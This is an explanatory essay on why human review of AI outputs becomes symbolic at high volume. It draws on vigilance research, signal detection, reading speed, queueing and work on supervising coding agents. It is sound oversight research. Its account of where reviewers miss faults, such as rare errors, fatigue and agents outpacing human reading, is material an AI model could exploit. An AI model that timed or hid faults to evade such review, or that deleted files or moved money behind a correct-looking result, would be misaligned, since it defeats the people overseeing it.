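# Why human oversight of AI systems becomes symbolic at high volume

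## When is human oversight effective, and when is it only nominal?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person watches what the system does and can step in to correct or stop it. Welfare agencies, hospitals and software companies rely on it as a safeguard because AI systems make mistakes that testing before release missed, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An organisation can increase a system's output by buying more computing power, but the people who check that output have only so many hours. Past some point, they still fill in and sign the same forms but catch few of the mistakes.

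In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer has seven hours a day to review 50 AI-drafted decisions on housing claims. That gives her a little over eight minutes for each, enough to open the file, compare the stated income with the payslips and ring the claimant if the two don't match. The agency then starts using the system for all its claims, and her queue grows to 500 a day. She has the same screen, the same approve and reject buttons and the same rule that a qualified officer must review every decision. But she now has only about 50 seconds for each one, including the time the file takes to load, which is too short for those checks. An auditor who measured oversight by counting log entries would still conclude that it had increased tenfold.

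Human oversight is effective when it measurably reduces how often an AI system causes harm, or how severe the harm is. It is nominal, or symbolic, when it exists in the procedure but has little effect on outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes much the same distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It contrasts involvement that improves a system's decisions with a "merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls nominal oversight "procedural theater".

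### Approval, live monitoring and review afterwards

People can oversee an AI system before, during or after its actions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg set out these options. With prior approval (a "human in the loop"), the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With live monitoring (a "human on the loop"), the system acts on its own while a person watches and has the power to stop it. Review afterwards may cover every output, a sample, or only the cases that someone complains about.

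The effect of overload depends on what happens to the items nobody reviews. When items need approval before they can go ahead, unreviewed ones wait, the queue grows, and eventually a manager asks why. Under live monitoring, unreviewed items go ahead. When review happens afterwards, they have already gone ahead, and nobody learns whether they were wrong. Overload is therefore at least visible when prior approval is required, until reviewers hide it by approving faster to clear the queue.

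Something similar seems to happen with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another so that the agent can continue, and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that relies partly on developers' own accounts, so it is not good evidence of how common the problem is.

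The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential form, since only then can a person prevent the harm. It accepts that agencies that make very many decisions will often have to review a sample afterwards, but by then a wrong decision may already have hurt somebody, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of the error. Mitchell and colleagues add that checking only the final output misses errors, since an agent can delete files or move money while producing a result that looks correct.

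Still, later review can reveal patterns that checking item by item cannot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which developers, for example, study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it if its performance drifts. No single housing file shows that the system refuses one group of claimants more often than another, so an officer could read every file properly and miss the disparity.

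### The Dagstuhl definition and the four conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where AI researchers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers tried to agree on what human oversight is. The paper defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

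This test measures outcomes, so hours of review and logged approvals do not count towards it. It implicitly compares the harm that occurs under oversight with the harm the system would have done without it.

Human oversight can be effective at three levels, each more demanding than the last. At the first, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, she also spots bad outputs from a system that appears to be working. At the third, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, she overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that she and the system together outperform either one alone. Leaving right outputs alone matters because reviewers can also do harm, as when a radiologist overrules a correct finding.

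A test of outcomes is hard to apply in advance. Harms surface months later or never, and few agencies have run the same system without a reviewer for comparison. A manager planning a review desk needs something to inspect beforehand.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, which the Dagstuhl group adopted. An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and which action would avert it), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They reason that an overseer who lacks any of these cannot reliably avert a risk.

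### How volume removes each condition

Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the option to make decisions that the workplace ignores by default. An override can also be a pseudo-option if the reviewer has only a split second to use it. Suppose instead that the benefits officer must spend fifteen minutes writing a justification for every rejection. Ten rejections then take two and a half hours and leave 33 seconds for each of the other 490 decisions. She can reject any one decision but does not have time to reject all the ones that deserve it. Sterz and colleagues would probably class this as an unattractive option rather than a fake one. Gaube and colleagues address this problem more directly, because they include the frequency of interventions and the effort each one takes among the factors that determine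 whether intervention is feasible.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so in practice advisers could not intervene meaningfully. Volume was one of several causes, and it is unclear from this account how much of the failure it explains.

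High volume affects epistemic access more directly than the other conditions for effective oversight. The officer with more work still has the payslips in the file, but Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must also notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly, and both take time. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who have seconds to judge each piece of content that an automated system has flagged. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents generate reasoning, plans, tool selections and instructions to those tools faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

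Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. The experts had a printed sample solution and less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases, or for the kinds of answer on which the system seemed weak. The workshops involved only four groups of three people and were about interface design, so they are better evidence of how hurried checking feels than of how many errors it lets through.

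Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues define it, includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A queue of 500 decisions can also make attention drift, because the four-hundredth looks much like the one before it. In their analysis, exhaustion undermines epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions all at once. An officer who is exhausted late in the day may therefore not provide the oversight that the manual describes.

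High volume changes overseers' intentions mostly through targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a failure of intentions, because staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. That seems a little too simple. A target high enough to change what staff aim for also leaves them less time to discover that a notice is wrong, so they probably lost epistemic access too.

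Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an officer who had 50 seconds and could not have found the fault is not morally responsible for missing it, even though her name is on the approval. They warn against reading this as a legal standard. An organisation that keeps her in this role has someone to blame but little protection against errors.

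### Prevalence, hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

The four conditions come without thresholds. Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. To find out how much a reviewer catches, one has to count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for bad outputs as a problem of signal detection, a framework from the psychology of perception in which an observer has to tell a signal from background noise. Suppose that a reviewer goes through 1,000 items, of which 20 contain a fault (the numbers are invented):

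| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound items | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that contain a fault, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that she wrongly flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low even though this reviewer is rather good, because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1.

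Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether oversight is effective. The reviewer in the table judges 947 of the 1,000 items correctly, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would judge 980 correctly while missing all 20 items that should have been rejected.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine is not a much better measure of oversight. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, but the reviewer in the table also accepts the system's output 93.5% of the time while catching four faults in five. Without knowing the officers' hit rate, we can't tell from 95% agreement whether they oversaw the system well or hardly at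 all.

Suppose 2% of the drafted decisions that the benefits officer reviews are wrong. At 50 decisions a day, she sees one faulty decision a day, and with a hit rate of 80% she misses about one in a working week. At 500 a day, she sees ten. If her hit rate drops to 20% because she has only 50 seconds for each decision, she catches two and misses eight. She now catches more than twice as many faults a day, which will look like an improvement in a quarterly report, but the number of wrong decisions that go out has risen from about one a week to forty.

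The hit rate is still incomplete because it gives every fault the same weight. A reviewer who catches sixteen misspelt names and misses four wrongful evictions also has a hit rate of 80%. This is a good reason to consider severity as well as frequency, as the Dagstuhl definition does.

### Too many items, too little time, or too hard to judge

When a reviewer misses faults, people tend to say that she was overwhelmed, which runs together three different causes.

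A reviewer may have too many items. Review capacity is the number of items a person or team can examine properly in a given time. If the officer needs eight minutes for each decision, she can review about 50 a day, and the other 450 exceed her capacity however hard she works. More staff or fewer items would solve this.

A reviewer may have too little time for each item even when there are few items, as when a single warning leaves three seconds to react. The time needed also depends on the question. EDPS compares checking that a picture shows a person driving with judging whether the same picture shows a traffic offence, which may well take longer.

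Some items may also be too hard for reviewers to judge at any speed. A reviewer without training in radiology will not find the tumour in a scan, however long they look. Mitchell and colleagues note that it can be practically impossible to determine why an agent chose a particular tool or changed its plan. More time or more reviewers of the same kind will not solve this problem. It requires reviewers with other expertise or a different system design.

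Oversight at high volume becomes symbolic mainly because reviewers have too many items and too little time for each. Organisations often handle the excess items by reducing the time spent on each one. An officer with 500 decisions in her queue could examine 50 properly and leave 450 unopened, which would show everybody that the agency was short of reviewers. If she must review every decision, she opens all 500 without enough time to examine them properly, and the record doesn't show the shortage.

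## How much can one person check?

The benefits officer can read about 200 words in 50 seconds, if the file opens at once and she does nothing else. In the eight minutes she used to have for each decision, she could read about 2,000. If a claim comes with payslips, a tenancy agreement and a landlord's letter, she may not get past the first page of the tenancy agreement in 50 seconds.

### Reading speed

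Both figures assume that she reads at the average adult speed. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. He traces the more familiar figure of 300 to early studies, several of which used a novel or short, easy paragraphs.

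Training is unlikely to take a reviewer far beyond this range. The eye moves in jumps, stopping four or five times a second and taking in seven or eight letters at each stop. Brysbaert cites a rough calculation that this comes to 280 words a minute. He also cites a review of speed reading, which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

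Checking is slower than reading, though it is hard to say by how much. In some of the old tests that Brysbaert describes, students had to find and mark a word that spoiled each paragraph, which is fairly close to what a reviewer does. They got through about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were easy, but on the harder Minnesota Speed of Reading test they managed 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The psychologist Tinker, who used the easy version, objected that the odd words in the harder tests were too difficult to notice in normal reading. Mistakes in AI drafts are often difficult to notice too, so the harder tests may be the better guide. The comparison is loose, since the students knew that every paragraph contained an error.

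### Memory, switching and the 10-bit estimate

A reviewer also has to remember the income on the payslip while she looks for the income in the draft. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the limits of human thinking, cites the psychologist Miller's estimate that people can hold seven items in working memory, plus or minus two. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who oversees an AI agent has to keep track of its goals, plan, current state and past actions. With three agents, that makes twelve things to remember, more than Miller's range allows, although an experienced developer may well remember a familiar plan and its progress as a single item.

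Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their main example is an advanced typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister explained this more intuitively to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, by saying that what a typist types in the next second could be any one of about 1,000 strings of letters. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one.

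Other activities give similar results. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise its starting position at about 12 bits a second, and a champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards at about 18. The senses, by contrast, gather around a billion bits a second.

The single number is a rough estimate, and it has critics. Zheng and Meister's own table puts reading English at 28 to 45 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it ignores how hard a typist presses each key. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). He and a colleague published a paper that year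 titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but mainly in learning. They estimate that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorbed only about two bits of information from the experience, even though it partly rewired their visual cortex. This does not answer Sauerbrei's point about walking, which is about controlling movement.

This dispute matters little for oversight, because checking a document is a conscious task. Reading speed is a more useful limit on a reviewer's capacity than the 10-bit estimate, because the benefits officer's time goes into reading and comparing the evidence. The verdict itself, to approve or reject, conveys at most one bit, and less if nearly all items are sound. If 2% of the officer's 500 decisions are wrong, a full day of perfect verdicts contains about 71 bits, which a typist could produce in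 seven seconds.

The same research does apply to people who supervise several things at once. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says that in practice people can have only one thought at a time. A person supervising three agents therefore has to switch between them, which takes effort. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. One of them turned to a second agent and then could not remember, or even find, what they had told the first. In the paper's survey of another 16 developers, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made a decision. These are self-reports, so they do not measure how many minutes each switch takes.

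### A million documents

Suppose an AI system writes one million documents of 500 words each. At 238 words a minute, a person needs just over two minutes to read each document and about 35,000 hours to read them all once. If the system writes that many every day, reading them all takes about 5,800 people, each reading for six hours a day.

This number depends on the assumed reading speed. At the fast end of Brysbaert's range, about 4,600 readers would be enough, and at the slow end it would take 7,900. Students who searched harder paragraphs for an odd word in 1928 read 154 words a minute, and at that speed it would take about 9,000 readers. If every document also contains one claim that takes five minutes to look up, the organisation needs nearly 20,000 people reading at average speed, before allowing for holidays, illness or second opinions.

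The imbalance already exists for a single AI agent. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced between 34 and 47 tokens a second. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, and an average adult reads about 5.3 of them a second. So an agent that writes without pausing produces enough text to keep between six and nine people reading constantly. Real agents do pause, for example while they wait for a test to finish. But Long and colleagues also cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that one user task generates roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words, which would take an average adult more than 13 minutes to read.

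### How a review queue grows

If items arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, the backlog grows without limit. The benefits officer falls behind by 450 decisions a day. After four working weeks she has a backlog of 9,000, which would take her 180 working days to clear even if nothing new arrived.

Long waits begin well before the work exceeds her capacity, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer who handles items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and the time each one takes varies widely around an average. Utilisation is the share of her time that the work takes up. In this model:

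average time in the system = average service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 90% utilisation, an average of nine claims are ahead of each new one, including the one on the officer's desk. She reviews those nine and then the new claim, at eight minutes each, so the new claim spends an average of 80 minutes in the system, ten times as long as its own review takes.

| Utilisation | Average number of claims ahead | Average time until decision, if a review takes 8 minutes |
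|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 80 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Delays in real queues are shorter if the work is more regular. If every review took exactly eight minutes, the average time from arrival to decision at 90% utilisation would drop from 80 minutes to 44. But as long as arrivals are random, the waiting time still rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. An agency that wants quick decisions therefore has to leave its reviewers some slack, which can look like waste in a budget.

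### Four ways to deal with the excess

When the work exceeds review capacity, an organisation can add people, let items wait, skip some of them, or spend less time on each.

Adding people works if the organisation can hire as fast as the system's output grows. The benefits agency needs eleven or twelve officers for 500 claims a day. Ten could handle that many in theory, but they would have no slack, and the queue would still grow out of control. If output doubles again, the agency needs another eleven or twelve.

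Waiting makes sense when the surge is temporary and the delay harms nobody. Neither condition holds at the benefits agency, where the 500 claims arrive every day and a tenant who waits months for housing support may lose her home.

Skipping items means that some go out without review. This can be a sensible policy if the agency chooses carefully which ones to sample.

A reviewer can immediately start spending less time on each item, without extra funding, a policy change or anyone's permission.

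However, people understand less when they read faster. In an experiment that Brysbaert describes, the reading researcher Carver showed people 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute and tested their comprehension. They understood less of each passage as the speed rose, but up to about 300 words a minute they still took in more per minute because they covered more text. Above that speed, they took in less per minute too. Other researchers have disputed where this peak lies. But if there is one, a reviewer who reads faster than that understands less of each item and less per minute, even though she finishes more items.

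*The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint without peer review or new data, proposes limiting the work instead, by setting hard caps on daily case loads and banning batch approval. It argues that tools cannot raise the biological limit on how much a person can process, because somebody still has to verify what the tools produce. This seems too strong. If software compares the stated income with the payslips in all 500 files, an officer can test that software on a few dozen files, which takes much less time than making all the comparisons herself. The argument is more convincing where no such mechanical check exists, and the preprint restricts its claims to uses where this is true and errors have very serious consequences.

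### How many agents can one person supervise?

A person who supervises AI agents faces the same arithmetic in a different form, since each agent works alone for a while and then needs attention. Research on people who control several robots offers a simple formula for how many they can handle, known as fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent runs alone + attention it needs) ÷ attention it needs

Suppose an agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. While it runs, its supervisor can give five minutes to each of four other agents, so she can handle five agents in total.

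The formula assumes that every agent runs on the same cycle, that the supervisor notices at once when one needs her, and that switching between agents takes no time. If she needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each visit lengthens to seven minutes and fan-out drops below four. With five agents, she is also busy 100% of the time, so whenever one takes longer than usual, the others have to wait.

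A more serious problem for oversight is that the formula takes as given how much attention an agent needs. A supervisor who cuts her visits from five minutes to two and a half can run nine agents instead of five, whether or not she still notices their mistakes. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than she can check. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that AI agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, 20 minutes of uninterrupted writing would take 70 minutes to read, which would reduce fan-out to about 1.3.

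In practice, developers seem to run more agents than that. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, most of whom worked with two to four sessions, and eight of whom usually had three open. The most each had run at once ranged from three to eight, though one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as one would expect near the limit of fan-out.

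All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Several coped by reading summaries. One developer read many of the notes on the agents' work but said, "I'm not looking at code."

Long and colleagues then tested whether a better interface helps. They gave 16 developers two small software projects, each with six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The developers used ordinary coding tools for one project and added ParallelPilot for the other. ParallelPilot plans the tasks, logs what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. The peak number of agents each developer ran at once averaged 2.31 with ordinary tools and 3.25 with ParallelPilot, and developers completed 63%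 more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot. They thought they could comfortably supervise four agents in future with it, compared with 2.56 without it.

But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment was short, the researchers were testing their own tool, and 15 of the 16 developers described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The most important limitation for oversight is that neither setup required anyone to review the code. Developers who had to read what the agents wrote would probably have managed fewer than 3.25.

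## Why do people miss faults when a system is usually right?

Even if the benefits agency hired enough officers to give every decision eight minutes again, the officers would still miss some faulty decisions. They might miss a larger share if the AI system rarely made mistakes. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, mostly by asking people to watch or search for something that seldom appears.

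### Mackworth's clock test

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces this research to 1943, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes how participants watched a six-inch pointer travel around a plain white surface. It moved the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants had to report these skips, which made up only about one in a hundred movements.

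Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, and those who stayed for two hours did not recover. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

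A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message encouraging participants to try harder also improved performance sharply, but it is unclear whether the encouragement or the interruption helped. Shalev calls the message motivating, while *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Giving participants feedback on their performance helped too, but reviewers of AI decisions seldom get any.

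A person watching an AI agent and waiting for it to do something wrong is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants, but an officer with a stack of files is not, because she has to act on every file. Hemmerich and colleagues compare vigilance to driving on a long, empty road, and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Shalev considers it an open question whether the decline in vigilance over an hour and the decline in sustained attention over minutes are the same phenomenon.

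Another psychologist, Hancock, argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes the watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people who monitor surveillance and military systems also get worse at detecting critical events over time. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading that found no such decline, perhaps because the stakes are much higher than in an experiment. They add that the curve, with its steep early drop, describes group averages and rarely fits individuals well. An agency that changes its reviewers every 30 minutes because of the clock test is therefore relying on a rough guide.

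### Less able, less willing or not looking

Some researchers think people get worse at monitoring over time because watching for a faint signal is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. This would explain why performance declines faster on harder tasks and after sleep loss. Others think the work is so dull that attention drifts. People report more mind-wandering as a task goes on, and they often perform better when researchers make the task more varied. One study found that performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later work has not always replicated this.

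These theories are about causes. It is also unclear what exactly changes in a reviewer who starts to miss faults. She may be less able to tell a faulty item from a sound one, less willing to flag a doubtful one, or simply not looking. Signal detection theory separates her ability, known as sensitivity or d′, from her criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before she flags something. In the standard version of the theory:

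d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer who caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of sound items has a d′ of about 2.5. Suppose she becomes more reluctant to flag items, and her false-alarm rate falls to 1%. If her d′ stays the same, her hit rate drops to about 56%. She now catches 11 of the 20 faulty items in every 1,000 instead of 16, although she can still tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before. Her precision rises from about 25% to just over 50%, so a manager who looked only at the items she flagged would think she had improved.

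This shift towards a stricter criterion is the most consistently supported part of the decrement. One explanation is that people expect too many targets at first and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. *The vigilance decrement* cites an analysis by the psychologist Craig (1978), who found strong support for this idea in 30 published studies.

Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity falls as well. See and colleagues (1995) found a decline in most of the 138 experimental conditions they analysed. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people make hardly any false alarms. If people then adopt a stricter criterion, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

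They tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw some words for other animals, which were meant to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, the stricter criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored much of the earlier research.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a different method and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. When other researchers applied the method to data from a larger study, lapses accounted for what had looked like lower sensitivity. The 2025 reviews therefore give more weight to the criterion and to lapses, although *The vigilance decrement* says it is unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity altogether. It also expresses doubt that any single theory can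 explain the whole decrement.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

A reviewer's accuracy depends on how often faults occur as well as on how long the reviewer has been looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People were much more likely to miss the tool when it was rarely there, and Wolfe and colleagues called the participants' performance "disturbingly inaccurate". Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and researchers have since reported it in airport security searches and medical screening.

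Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target, as they do late in a long watch. They also seem to stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. An officer who has opened 200 files without faults may stop checking the next one after the payslips, before reaching the tenancy agreement.

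The effect can be very large for things that almost never appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were not professional screeners, and rarely seen items may also be harder to recognise.

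A particular kind of fault can be rare, and so easy to miss, even where faults in general are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion in the tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Likewise, a benefits officer may get good at finding income errors, which she sees every day, but overlook a draft that applies the rules for the wrong type of tenancy.

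How much the effect can be reduced depends on why people miss the target. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that people often see the target but press the wrong key because they have got used to answering quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. An undo button helps reviewers who notice a fault just after answering, but not if they stopped looking before they reached it.

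### When the AI system makes a tenth as many mistakes

If an AI system improves and its reviewer gets worse, whether more or fewer faults get through depends on which changes faster:

faults missed = number of items × fault rate × miss rate

When the fault rate falls tenfold and the number of items stays the same, fewer faults get through unless the miss rate rises at least tenfold. The table uses invented hit rates to show what happens to 10,000 decisions if the system's fault rate falls from 2% to 0.2%.

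| Fault rate | Reviewer's hit rate | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2 | 18 |

The public is better off in every row after the first. A reviewer who originally missed 20% of faults cannot become ten times worse, since nobody can miss more than 100%. Even if she stopped looking, only 20 faulty decisions would go out instead of 40. A reviewer's decline can cancel the whole improvement only if she originally caught at least 90% of faults.

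Suppose a reviewer's detection rates match those in the baggage game. If she catches 92% of faults when 1% of items are faulty, she misses 8 faults per 10,000 items. If the AI system improves and only 0.1% of items are faulty, but she catches only 27% of those faults, she misses about 7. Almost as many faults get through, even though the system makes a tenth as many. Real reviewers' detection rates may not fall this much, because the game's figures reflect how often each type of illegal item appeared, not how often bags contained anything illegal.

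Her own contribution shrinks in any case. At eight minutes each, 10,000 decisions take about 1,330 hours to review. If 2% of decisions are faulty and she catches 80% of those, the agency pays for a little over eight hours of work per fault caught. In the last row of the table, that rises to about 670 hours. This might be worthwhile if each fault could kill somebody, but it would be hard to justify for most benefits decisions. If she also wrongly overturned 1% of the sound decisions, she would introduce about 100 errors while removing two, and claimants would be better off without her review.

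These figures assume the agency still makes only 10,000 decisions. If it responds to the improvement by using the system for 100,000, the number of faulty decisions returns to 200. At a hit rate of 50%, reviewers miss 100 of them, compared with 40 before the system improved. So a more accurate system reduces total harm only if the agency expands its use no faster than the error rate falls, or if reviewers catch enough of the additional faults to compensate.

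### Why attention becomes expensive

A reviewer may also reasonably decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations have to pay more to motivate people to check them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the agency cannot see how carefully an officer checks, so it pays her a bonus for every decision that turns out to be right. Checking a decision properly costs her effort that she values at £1, and finds any fault. If 2% of drafts are faulty, checking raises her chance of the bonus by two percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £50 to make it worth her while. If only 0.2% are faulty, it must be at least £500. In general:

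minimum bonus = cost of effort ÷ fault rate

If each faulty decision costs the agency £10,000, checking saves an average of £200 per decision at a fault rate of 2%, and the agency can afford the £50 bonus. At 0.2%, checking saves only £20 and requires a £500 bonus, which the agency would pay on almost every decision because almost every decision is right. Checking would still be worthwhile, since it saves £20 for £1 of effort, but this bonus scheme makes it far too expensive.

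In this version, the result depends on what the agency rewards. If it paid the officer only for faults caught, at £500 each, the average cost would return to £1 per decision. But the agency would have to confirm that every fault was real, and the officer would have a reason to flag doubtful cases. Another way to reward checking is to plant known errors among the real ones.

Bastani and Cachon reason about what rational people would do, but do not measure how reviewers behave. Wharton says professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That may be too pessimistic about jobs like radiology, where people have strong reasons to care about what they miss. However, there is some evidence that people do cut back. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That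 is sensible if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but dangerous otherwise. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the system is and adjust their effort to the wrong level.

According to Wharton, a manager might therefore rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A system that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is more attractive. If nearly all the faults are in claims from self-employed tenants, the officer can concentrate on those claims, where she finds faults often enough for checking to feel worthwhile.

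### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

An attentive reviewer with a good reason to check can still miss a fault because she no longer knows how to find it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process operators, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a company automates most of a job, the operator has to monitor the system and do whatever it cannot. She no longer does the routine work that kept her skills up, but she has to step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, which are likely to be the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although managers might expect them to need less.

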